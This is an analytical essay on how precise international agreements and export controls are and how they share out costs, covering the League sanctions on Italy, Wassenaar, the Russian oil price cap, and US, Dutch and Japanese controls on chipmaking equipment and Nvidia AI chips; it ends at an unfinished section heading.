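A vague rule does less harm when a court can interpret it. American competition law bans "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and judges have given that phrase an increasingly exact meaning. Most international agreements have no such court, so the governments that made a vague promise also decide what it means. Precision matters more in these agreements because it leaves governments less room to interpret their promises in their own favour. Governments can also use precision to limit a third party's power. When states negotiated the International Criminal Court in 1998,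 the United States wanted exact definitions of each crime so that the court would have less discretion.

CoCom doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Its lists were very precise but had no legal force, and it relied on the members' veto over exceptions instead of a judge. That collective supervision of individual sales may have mattered as much as the lists.

### What did the members give up?

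High compliance can be misleading, because governments choose what to promise. Downs and colleagues compare them to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. By this measure, the 1972 treaty that first limited US and Soviet nuclear missiles had little depth. It froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction.

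Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs the threat of only two periods of punishment. Even the threat of endless punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

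Downs and colleagues cite world trade rules and European integration in support, since enforcement in both became stronger as the commitments became deeper. They acknowledge that the treaties that made large cuts in missiles and conventional forces in Europe at the end of the Cold War are an awkward case, because they had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties were shallower than they look, since the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but the judgement depends on guessing what would have happened without the treaties.

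The depth of an export control is the amount of trade its members give up. A country that bans exports of a machine its firms don't make will comply fully without giving up any trade. A high-cost member can also make a deep commitment shallow during negotiations by narrowing the control until its main products are exempt. Its later compliance would then be weak evidence of whether the agreement could survive real losses.

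No statistical study appears to have scored export-control agreements for precision and compared how long they lasted. The large sanctions data sets record who took part and whether an international institution was involved, but not how exact the promises were. The argument that detail helps therefore rests on formal models and individual cases. In the cases below, precision never changed while everything else stayed the same.

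### Italy, 1935–36

When Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, members of the League of Nations had already accepted the principle, in Article 16 of its Covenant, that they must cut off trade and finance with a member that went to war in breach of its obligations. Within 16 days, a committee had adopted five proposals for doing so. Time reported that members would sell Italy no arms, give it no credit, buy nothing from it and help one another with the losses. They also banned some other exports to Italy, but a British proposal to stop all sales failed. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* notes that oil and coal were among the goods not banned.

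The bans were precise. The version in the Irish Statute Book lists individual poison gases and forbids both loans to the Italian government and subscriptions to such loans. But the bans left out oil, and exact wording about arms and credit could not make up for that.

Brandon University's *Collective failure* gives several reasons for that omission. An oil embargo might have provoked an Italian attack on League members, and the French government wanted to preserve its informal alliance with Italy. The United States, which was not a League member, produced two thirds of the world's oil, and its oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold during the crisis. *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006) concludes that Italian industry would have survived a coal embargo if Germany had kept supplying it, but that Italy was vulnerable on oil if the embargo covered the heavy residues left after refining. Members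 had therefore left out the item most likely to hurt Italy, though they probably could not have cut off its oil without American help. Smith's study of British policy adds that Britain led the effort but would not accept any measure likely to bring its forces into conflict with Italy's, a refusal that better drafting would not have changed.

The losses were very unequal. Italy had been buying about a fifth of Yugoslavia's exports. Romania's exports to Italy, including a lot of oil, had risen from 624 million lei in the first half of 1934 to 1,025 million in the first half of 1935, according to the newspaper report *Economic Sanctions*. The report described recent Italian orders from Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia as "a kind of bribe" to make them hesitate over sanctions. The Soviet Union used the same tactic on Argentina in 1980.

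The members most exposed wanted compensation. According to another press report, *A Deadlock*, Greece proposed financial payments, with support from the Soviet Union and Turkey, and Romania made a similar demand. Britain opposed both payments and tariff preferences and suggested larger import quotas instead. The resulting scheme, Proposal V, promised mutual support without specifying how much any country would receive. On 30 October, the United Press Association's *Application of Sanctions* reported that 32 countries were applying the financial measures and 29 the trade measures, but only 12 had accepted mutual assistance. Britain had still not ratified mutual assistance when members chose 18 November as the starting date, according to *Time*.

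Hansard (1936), the record of the British parliament, shows the dispute that followed from leaving the amount open. In July 1936 a member of parliament asked whether Yugoslavia had received the adequate compensation it had been promised. The minister, Viscount Cranborne, said Britain had fulfilled its obligations. The member suggested that Yugoslavia's recent treaty with Germany was a sign of dissatisfaction, and Cranborne disagreed. Either view was defensible because there was no figure to compare with what Yugoslavia had received.

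Yet Yugoslavia stayed until the League's members lifted the sanctions together on 15 July 1936, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia. A vague promise of help may have been enough to keep it in for eight months, or it may have stayed because it had its own reasons to fear Italy. Either way, the sanctions are a better example of a shallow restriction that held than of a coalition that broke up because some members bore high costs.

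### The same kind of list, but no veto over sales

Like CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement lists goods in technical detail, but each member decides for itself which sales to approve, and the others can no longer veto them. For some of the listed items, a member must notify the others if it approves a sale that another member has just refused.

This makes Wassenaar the clearest evidence that precise lists are not enough. The comparison with CoCom is imperfect, though, because the common enemy had gone and Wassenaar's membership was much larger and included Russia. Under its founding document, the arrangement isn't directed against any state or group of states. Governments with such different interests would probably have refused a stricter system.

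Changing the list is also slow. CSIS reports that all members must agree, that they can normally make changes only once a year, and that adding an item can take up to three years. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, which argues for a new and smaller arrangement, says that Russia has blocked controls on emerging technologies since 2022. A precise list becomes outdated faster than a general principle when technology changes and members cannot update the list. Members may impose stricter controls of their own, and some now coordinate these informally in what officials call "Wassenaar minus one".

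Wassenaar has lasted thirty years, but it requires little of its members in any particular case. A government that dislikes the effect of a listing can grant the licence, so the member that bears most of the cost has no need to leave.

### The price cap on Russian oil

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their firms from shipping or insuring seaborne Russian crude oil unless the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. They wanted to reduce Russia's income without removing its oil from the market. EU members had argued over the exact figure. Poland wanted a cap of about $30, while Greece, Cyprus and Malta, whose shipping industries had the most business to lose, wanted one higher than $60.

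The EU also committed in writing to review the cap every two months and aim to keep it at least 5% below the average market price. In early 2023 Russia's main export grade, Urals, traded at about $50, so a $60 cap restricted very little. This rule implied a cut, but governments still had to agree to it, and they left the cap at $60 until September 2025.

In July 2025 the EU replaced this with a formula that periodically resets the cap to 15% below the recent average price of Urals crude. The cap fell to $47.60 that September and to $44.10 in February 2026. Britain also moved to $47.60. The United States, which had done the most to promote the original cap, kept its own at $60. In October 2025 it directly sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil.

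The first revision rule set when governments would discuss the cap, while the second changes the cap automatically unless they block it. That difference probably matters more than how precise either rule is. With an automatic formula, members don't have to renegotiate whenever the price moves, but the formula binds only those who accept it, and the coalition ended up with two caps. The price was hard to verify because traders could falsify invoices or hide part of the payment in freight charges. Russia also assembled a fleet of tankers that didn't need Western insurance.

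### The case for staying vague

Demanding detail at the outset can prevent any agreement. Abbott and colleagues argue that imprecision is usually deliberate, and Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, find that governments often prefer less precise and less binding arrangements. A general promise lets governments start cooperating before they know how the costs will be distributed, and they may add the details later. The ozone convention of 1985 contained few exact commitments, but within two years its members had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set precise limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

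Shallow commitments may also help explain that success. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the protocol mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. If so, it shows that a vague agreement can lead to a detailed one when the details require little extra from members. A member facing high costs has more reason to stop at the general promise.

Another disadvantage of precise thresholds is that firms can design around them, because a more exact rule makes it clearer what they may still sell. Nvidia did this when it made chips for China that fell just inside the US limits. The government can lower the threshold, but each revision reopens negotiations over whose products it will restrict.

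One remedy is to combine an exact list with a general standard. The original European competition rules banned specific practices, such as price fixing, and also any agreement between firms that distorted competition. Under world trade rules, a country can complain that another has deprived it of an expected benefit, even if the other has broken no specific provision. A similar clause in an export-control agreement could cover products that firms design to evade the list. But someone would have to apply the clause, as a court did for the European rules and dispute panels do for the trade rules. Without such a body, members would argue over whether a slightly slower chip was an evasion or an ordinary product, and the exporter's own government would decide.

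### Exempting countries with equivalent controls

Since September 2024 the United States has sought agreement on detail without a joint negotiation. That month BIS restricted exports of quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other technologies that Wassenaar had not listed. It waived its licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. In December 2024 it used a similar incentive when it expanded the foreign direct product rule. According to CSIS, the expanded rule covers chipmaking equipment and advanced memory chips sold from South Korea, but South Korea might gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

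Russia can't veto this approach, and countries can join one at a time. A government that joins applies its own law to its own firms, which avoids part of the objection Britain raised over the Siberian pipeline. The exemption is also a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because only countries that do their part receive it.

But the United States alone decides what counts as equivalent. It can check fairly easily whether another country's list contains the same machine with the same parameters, but it is much harder to judge in advance whether that country's officials will refuse the same applications. The approach could therefore reproduce Wassenaar's main weakness among a friendlier group. The exemption also gives a country less reason to comply if it thinks a later administration may change the terms.

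Two years of experience is little evidence of durability, and even the early adoptions are hard to interpret. Britain, Canada, France and Spain introduced controls on quantum computers before the US exemption existed, so they qualified for it through decisions they had made for other reasons. A better test would be a country that adopted a costly control to qualify and kept it after its firms began to lose sales.

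Washington has also begun to offer larger rewards and make larger threats. A US trade agreement with Taiwan, described in Just Security, offers better access to the American market and in return obliges Taiwan to align its export controls with US controls. In April 2026 a US House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill that would give allies 240 days to match certain US restrictions before the United States applied its own law to their equipment makers. The Dutch government objected that this would infringe its sovereignty.

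Larger incentives may be necessary, because the basic exemption is least valuable to the member with the highest compliance costs. It saves exporters a licence application when they trade with friendly countries, or exempts their products from US law. It does not replace the orders a manufacturer loses in the target country, and a government that adopts the equivalent control has to block those orders itself.

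## How are the costs of chipmaking equipment controls divided?

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It had consulted its allies, but no other country that supplied the equipment had agreed to match the restrictions. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published early the next year, calls acting first a major diplomatic gamble and gives two reasons for it. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could, so waiting would have let them stockpile more. The United States also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs that it refused to bear itself.

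### Why the United States needed two partners

Nearly every Chinese chip factory used American tools, and the October rules listed eleven types of advanced equipment for which there was no foreign substitute. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace them on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Firms in those countries had little reason to compete with the Americans in these products, because developing a rival tool could cost billions and win only a small, unprofitable share of the market. Once American firms had to leave China, a Dutch or Japanese firm could have had that market to itself and used the profits to challenge them elsewhere. CSIS does not show how it arrived at a year or two, which seems short for such difficult machines. But even if replacement had taken longer, American firms would have lost their customers and China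 would still have obtained the tools.

Lithography was different because Dutch and Japanese firms made more than 99% of the world's lithography scanners and steppers in 2019. Washington therefore wanted both governments to stop their firms from selling replacements for American equipment and from selling their own advanced lithography machines. As in the Siberian pipeline dispute, the second request was harder to accept because it meant losing existing customers.

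### The understanding of January 2023

The three governments reached an agreement in late January 2023. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since the governments had not settled all the details. They did not publish the agreement, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. People who knew its contents told CSIS that it covered both American requests.

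The Netherlands had granted no licences to export EUV machines to China since 2019. Wassenaar's list gave it no basis for restricting DUV immersion machines, but EU law lets a member state control unlisted items on its own, for example for reasons of public security. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that the government would restrict some DUV machines this way. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, the letter mentioned neither China nor the United States, and one of its stated aims was to maintain Dutch technological leadership.

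The same month, Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment, to start in July. Its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the controls were not aimed at any particular country and would have a limited effect on Japanese firms' earnings. China's foreign minister told his Japanese counterpart that Japan "should not help a villain do evil".

The Dutch rules took effect in September 2023 and covered ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, but not the older 1970i and 1980i. The United States required a licence for those two older models only for sales to a small number of advanced fabs, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers. It wants much tighter controls, so these data are more useful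 than its commentary. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for the 1970i and 1980i. This transferred the licensing decision from the US government to the Dutch government but did not close the Chinese market, since the committee still described the machines a year later as banned only for particular Chinese firms.

### Three sets of rules

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
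|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023, extended in September 2024 |
| Machines | Eleven types at first, later more than three dozen | 23 types, including etching, deposition, cleaning and lithography tools | Chiefly DUV immersion machines, in addition to EUV |
| Destinations | China | All countries | No country named as the target |
| End users | Any American tool, if the buyer makes advanced chips | Limits on some tools for some buyers | Limits on some tools for some buyers |
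| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs, case by case for many foreign-owned ones | The government decides | The government decides |
| Servicing | Americans need a licence to service tools in fabs that make advanced chips | No comparable restriction | No comparable restriction |

Japan's rule looks the broadest because it covers every destination, but its effect on China depends on how many applications Japanese officials refuse.

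The largest difference is in the row on end users. Under American rules, exporters need a licence to send tools that are useful only for advanced chips anywhere in China. For tools that can make both old and new chips, they need one only if the factory makes advanced chips, such as processors of the 16-nanometre generation or better. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could therefore still buy these tools from America for its 28-nanometre factories but not for its 14-nanometre ones. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, no ally comparably restricts the supply of all tools to the firms that the United States has restricted. The foreign direct product rule does little to fill this gap, because its extension in December 2024 exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

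### Which gaps come from separate rules?

Japan's controls started nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls eleven months after. Chinese buyers bought equipment during these delays and kept buying afterwards. The committee's figures for China's share of ASML's lithography machine sales, by number of units, are as follows.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
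| Dry lithography (older technology) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Immersion sales kept rising in 2024 because buyers turned to the 1980i. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. A fab can use the 1980i to make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently than with a newer machine. The 1980i is also a normal choice for 28-nanometre chips, which the United States had deliberately left China free to make. The committee says buyers could be diverting machines to advanced production, but it doesn't show how many. The share of dry machines also rose steeply, so some of the growth probably reflects a general expansion of Chinese chipmaking.

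The Dutch government may have broken the understanding by leaving out the 1980i, or it may have won that exemption in the negotiations. In early 2023 CSIS inferred from American goals that the agreed controls most likely covered immersion machines as well as EUV. Nobody outside the three governments can check what they agreed. Secrecy lowered the risk of Chinese retaliation, but it also makes it difficult for a parliament or a rival toolmaker to hold any of the governments to the agreement.

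Delays in updating the rules create further gaps. In October 2024, the committee's chairman and its senior Democrat warned the Japanese and Dutch governments that controls would lose their effect if changes took a year or more. A joint text would not solve this problem unless it included a procedure for revising the rules.

Other gaps come from US licensing. When the United States blacklisted SMIC in December 2020, it adopted a lenient licensing policy for tools not needed to make the most advanced chips. Over the next four years, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates. Officials approved 110, denied 22, and either returned the rest or had not yet decided on them. The approved tools may well have been for older chips, as the policy intended.

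American rules that name individual buyers also don't cover new buyers until they are listed. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, sold $900 million less in 2024 than in 2023 to firms already on US restricted lists. But over the same period, its sales to all the firms that were on those lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that new firms were buying in place of the restricted ones. If so, this gap would have remained even if the Dutch and Japanese had copied the American blacklist exactly.

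Despite these gaps, the controls have probably had an effect. The committee found that China's capacity to make advanced processors had grown little since 2020. It cited a US government estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, was making no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Another analysis put the figure at 800,000 because of stockpiled memory.

### Who may repair the machines?

A control on new machines does not cover those already in China. In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended denying licences for advanced lithography machines, partly because this would limit Chinese firms' ability to repair or replace equipment. US rules require American citizens and companies to get a licence before servicing machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. A Dutch or Japanese engineer may therefore be free to repair a machine that an American engineer would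 need a licence to repair.

ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the US government later restricted. Officials had approved none of these applications when the House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed them. The committee takes the applications as a sign that ASML was trying to meet these customers' full maintenance needs. One would also expect such applications from a firm that follows the rules. Most of ASML's exports from the Netherlands need no American approval.

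ASML's sales figures give an idea of what a servicing ban would cost it. China accounted for 36% of its total sales in 2024 and, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (2026), 41% of its system sales, which cover machines but not services or upgrades. These shares imply that Chinese customers spent roughly €1.2 billion on services and upgrades that year, or about 4% of ASML's total sales. A ban could affect many machines at little direct cost to ASML.

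The indirect cost could be larger, because a Chinese fab would have less reason to buy a new machine if the supplier's government might later forbid the supplier to repair it. Even the committee, which wants to restrict allied servicing, would let officials license servicing needed to protect the integrity of some controlled machines.

### Sales to China went up

Five firms make an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value. In 2024 they sold China $38 billion of products and services, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their sales rose from about 25% to 39%. The shares for each firm in the table come from the committee's investigation, as reported by TrendForce (2025) and Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The dollar amounts are estimates based on the committee's other figures and ASML's accounts, and the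 firms' financial years differ.

| Firm | Country | Main products | China's share of 2024 sales | Sales to China, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography | 36% | 11.6 |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, etching, deposition, cleaning | 44% | 5.8 |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning | 42% | 6.3 |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and process control | 41% | 14.3 together with Applied Materials |
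| Applied Materials | United States | Most steps except lithography | 36% | (see KLA) |

Nikon, the Japanese lithography firm, had less to lose than ASML, which has about 83% of the lithography market. Nikon and Canon, another Japanese firm, mainly sell machines for older chips. But Nikon also makes immersion machines, so without Japan's controls it could have tried to take the orders that the Dutch government had forbidden ASML to fill. Nikon matters to the coalition more for those potential sales than for its present ones.

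The controls may have cost the toolmakers money even though their sales rose. They might have sold more without the controls, and customers who stockpile this year may buy less later. State support also kept Chinese demand high. State-owned firms provided 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and such firms can keep buying when an ordinary business would wait for better prices.

### ASML in 2025 and 2026

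Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales in 2025 range from 27% to 33%, mostly because they measure different things. The 33% is a share of system sales. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026) gives the same number as a share of revenue, probably confusing the two. The 27% matches China's share of system sales in the second quarter alone. The Edge Singapore reports that the share rose to 42% in the third quarter, so a single quarter is a poor guide to the year.

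*Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report, lists system sales of €24.5 billion and total sales of €32.7 billion. A third of system sales is about €8.1 billion, or 25% of total sales before adding any services. If Chinese customers bought the same share of ASML's services and upgrades as in 2024, China's share of total sales was just under 30%.

In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected sales to China to "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026 China's share of equipment sales had fallen to 23%, behind Taiwan at 32% and South Korea at 31%, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reported.

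China's share fell by ten percentage points, mainly because ASML sold much more to everyone else. ASML's equipment sales that quarter were about €8.4 billion, so China bought roughly €1.9 billion, close to its 2025 quarterly average of €2.0 billion.

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, but sources differ on which revenue this covers. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) gives it as a share of systems revenue, while International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) gives it as a share of total sales. If services make up the same part of sales all year as in the third quarter, 20% of systems revenue would mean that machine sales to China were about a fifth lower than in 2025. With 20% of total sales, combined sales of machines and services to China would fall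 by less than a tenth. ASML underestimated China's share for 2025, when it expected about 25% and ended the year at 33% of system sales.

### Did competitors take American orders?

The best evidence of backfilling comes from sales to Chinese firms that were on US restricted lists at the time. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to such firms fell by 56%, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to them more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively. The House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that American controls left foreign toolmakers free to make sales that American toolmakers could not.

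That is true of what the law allowed, but the figures overstate how much business moved from American firms to Dutch and Japanese ones. American sales fell by about $1 billion while Dutch and Japanese sales rose by at least $2.8 billion, so most of the increase can't have replaced American sales over those two years. Most of ASML's sales are of lithography machines, which the American firms don't make. The lists of restricted firms also grew. Washington blacklisted the memory maker YMTC in December 2022, so a sale to YMTC counts as a sale to a restricted firm in 2023 but not a year earlier. The share of the two firms' Chinese revenue that came from restricted firms rose by only half, so much of the increase came from their general growth in China.

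Tokyo Electron is the better test because it competes directly with the American firms. Its $1.23 billion in sales to these customers in 2024 is a rough upper limit on the business it could have taken from those firms, since it would have made some of the sales anyway. That limit is about 3% of what China spent with the five toolmakers. An American firm that lost an order to Tokyo Electron would still have suffered a real loss, and the customer would have got its equipment anyway.

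The American losses may have grown since. In 2024, two of the American toolmakers made 20% of their worldwide sales to Chinese firms that were on the lists by February 2025, but only 2% to firms already listed at the time of sale. Within months, then, Washington had restricted customers that accounted for about 18% of the two firms' sales. ASML and Tokyo Electron could in most cases still supply these customers. Early figures for 2025 suggest that they did not move quickly to replace the American suppliers, because their sales to restricted firms were slightly below the 2024 level.

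Chinese toolmakers have gained too. They had 6% of their home market in 2020, 14% in 2023 and, according to Caixin Global, 21% in the second quarter of 2025. Their gains have come mainly outside lithography, so American and Japanese firms have lost more to them than ASML has. The controls may explain only part of this, since China had already set targets in 2015 for making its own tools.

### Nexperia and the carmakers

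China's first responses to the controls included a cybersecurity review of the American memory chip maker Micron and refusals to approve mergers of American chip firms. In 2025 the costs also fell on European carmakers, which make neither chips nor chipmaking equipment.

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned firm headquartered in the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips that cars need for airbags, lighting and power systems. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, describes how it became part of the dispute. The United States put Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025 it extended such restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia.

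The Dutch government then used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October the firm's chief executive was suspended, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips, more than 70% of which go to China for assembly, testing or packaging. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that they might have to close factories. Carmakers could not easily switch to other chips, because few had passed the same reliability tests.

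The crisis eased when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, and on 1 November China announced that it would relax the export ban. The Dutch government also gave up its control of the firm. European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

China did this in response to the Dutch seizure of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, as well as to controls on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under American pressure. But court documents show that Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might get an exemption from the Entity List if it removed its chief executive, so the American rule probably influenced them.

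The case shows that export figures for the controlled goods can miss much of the cost. Volkswagen's losses do not appear in any toolmaker's accounts, and a payment to ASML would not cover them. The costs also fell partly on Germany and Sweden, which had made neither of the decisions that set off the dispute. Tan argues that allies who bear such costs without being consulted will eventually stop cooperating. The Netherlands has kept its equipment controls so far, but after just seeing car factories threatened, its government may well give more weight to the risk of retaliation next time.

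### Does the Netherlands bear most of the cost?

The three American toolmakers had the most Chinese sales at stake in 2024, with about $20.6 billion, compared with $11.6 billion for ASML and $5.8 billion for Tokyo Electron. Relative to the size of its economy, however, the Netherlands had the most at stake. ASML's sales to China equaled about 1% of Dutch GDP, while Tokyo Electron's equaled roughly 0.15% of Japan's GDP and the American firms' about 0.07% of US GDP. These percentages are rough because Japan has other toolmakers and part of ASML's revenue goes to suppliers abroad, such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes all of ASML's lenses and mirrors.

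More importantly, these figures count sales that the firms made, so they measure what each country could lose from a complete ban. ASML has so far lost much less than that because its Chinese customers switched to an older model when they could no longer buy the newer ones. The one large exception is EUV. ASML has never been able to sell these machines in China, so the loss doesn't appear as a fall in its sales.

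The cost of a further ban to ASML would depend on how many other customers were waiting for machines. In 2024 China bought 70% of ASML's immersion machines. In 2025 demand outside China for machines that make ordinary chips remained weak, and stronger Chinese sales made up for it. A ban in either year would probably have left ASML with unsold machines. If it had lost all its Chinese system sales in 2025 and found no other buyers, it would have lost about €4.3 billion in gross profit at its average margin, nearly as much as the €4.7 billion it spent on research and development.

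By late 2026, however, ASML expected demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028, and some customers were asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML (2026) put its capacity for immersion machines at around 130 for the year and planned to add 30% in 2027. When customers are waiting, a seller that can't ship a machine to China can sell it to the next customer and loses little. This applies less to dry machines, which are mostly used for older chips. Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea may not want as many of them.

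ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, similarly argued that if China were excluded, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". KLA's chief executive said it mattered little to his firm where customers built their factories. Executives have reason to reassure investors and to stress their losses to governments. But the queue for ASML's machines supports what Wennink said, at least while the AI boom lasts.

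American toolmakers are in a weaker position than ASML. They face the strictest rules, which cover ordinary tools and servicing as well as advanced machines, and competitors in Japan and increasingly in China can replace them. ASML has no Chinese rival of comparable quality, although a Chinese firm has reportedly built a prototype DUV machine that SMIC is testing. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, called the likelihood of a major Chinese competitor "pretty low", but acknowledged that restrictions would give China more reason to develop one.

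The claim that the Netherlands bears most of the cost is not well supported for the period up to 2026. American firms have probably given up more orders, and Dutch losses have been modest apart from EUV. The Netherlands could still be the high-cost member, since it probably gains less from the controls than Japan or the United States does. It is also the most exposed to further controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to ban sales of older immersion machines to all of China, and most of the lost sales would be ASML's.

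## What changes when the leading state's own firms pay most?

A wider ban on lithography machines would fall mainly on the Netherlands, but a ban on finished AI chips falls first on the United States. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips that developers use outside China, so it has the most to lose in direct sales. It also has more influence in Washington than any Dutch or Japanese toolmaker.

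### Chips that fit the rules

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or about 5,000. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

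Nvidia kept the processing power of its A100 and H100 chips, cut the speed at which they exchange data with other chips, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. BIS, quoted by CSIS, said such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. R1's release surprised investors so much that the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 3.1% in a day.

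In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its limit on the speed at which chips exchange data. Its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covered any data-centre chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more. It also covered some weaker chips with a high score for their size, so that firms could not sell several small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20 chip.

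| Chip | Processing score | Exchange speed, GB per second | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's score but faster memory, which helps more with running a finished model than with training one.

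### What has Nvidia lost?

When the Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company warned of $5.5 billion in write-offs, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. Nvidia had designed the chip for China and had few other buyers for it. In May, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said the firm's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He expected that market to be worth $50 billion in 2026.

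If Nvidia had kept 95% of a $50 billion Chinese market, it would have sold $47.5 billion of chips there in 2026, or about 0.16% of US GDP. ASML's sales to China were far smaller but came to about 1% of Dutch GDP. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and three months of sales to the whole Chinese market, about $12.5 billion, would have added only about a tenth to that.

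The real loss is probably smaller. Huang had a reason to give a high figure, and Chinese rivals would have taken some of the market even without controls. Nvidia can also use scarce manufacturing capacity to make chips for other customers.

### From a ban to a 25% share

When the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again in August 2025, Nvidia and its American rival AMD reportedly agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, whose performance score is more than three times the 2023 limit. He said he had agreed this with President Xi and that the government would take 25% of sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips.

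In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China can't exceed half of those to American customers for domestic use, and can't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to those customers. Chinese buyers must have compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

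The US government collects its share as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, this detour added to Chinese officials' fears that the chips contained hidden vulnerabilities. Collecting the share this way therefore gave China a reason not to buy them.

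### How many chips arrived?

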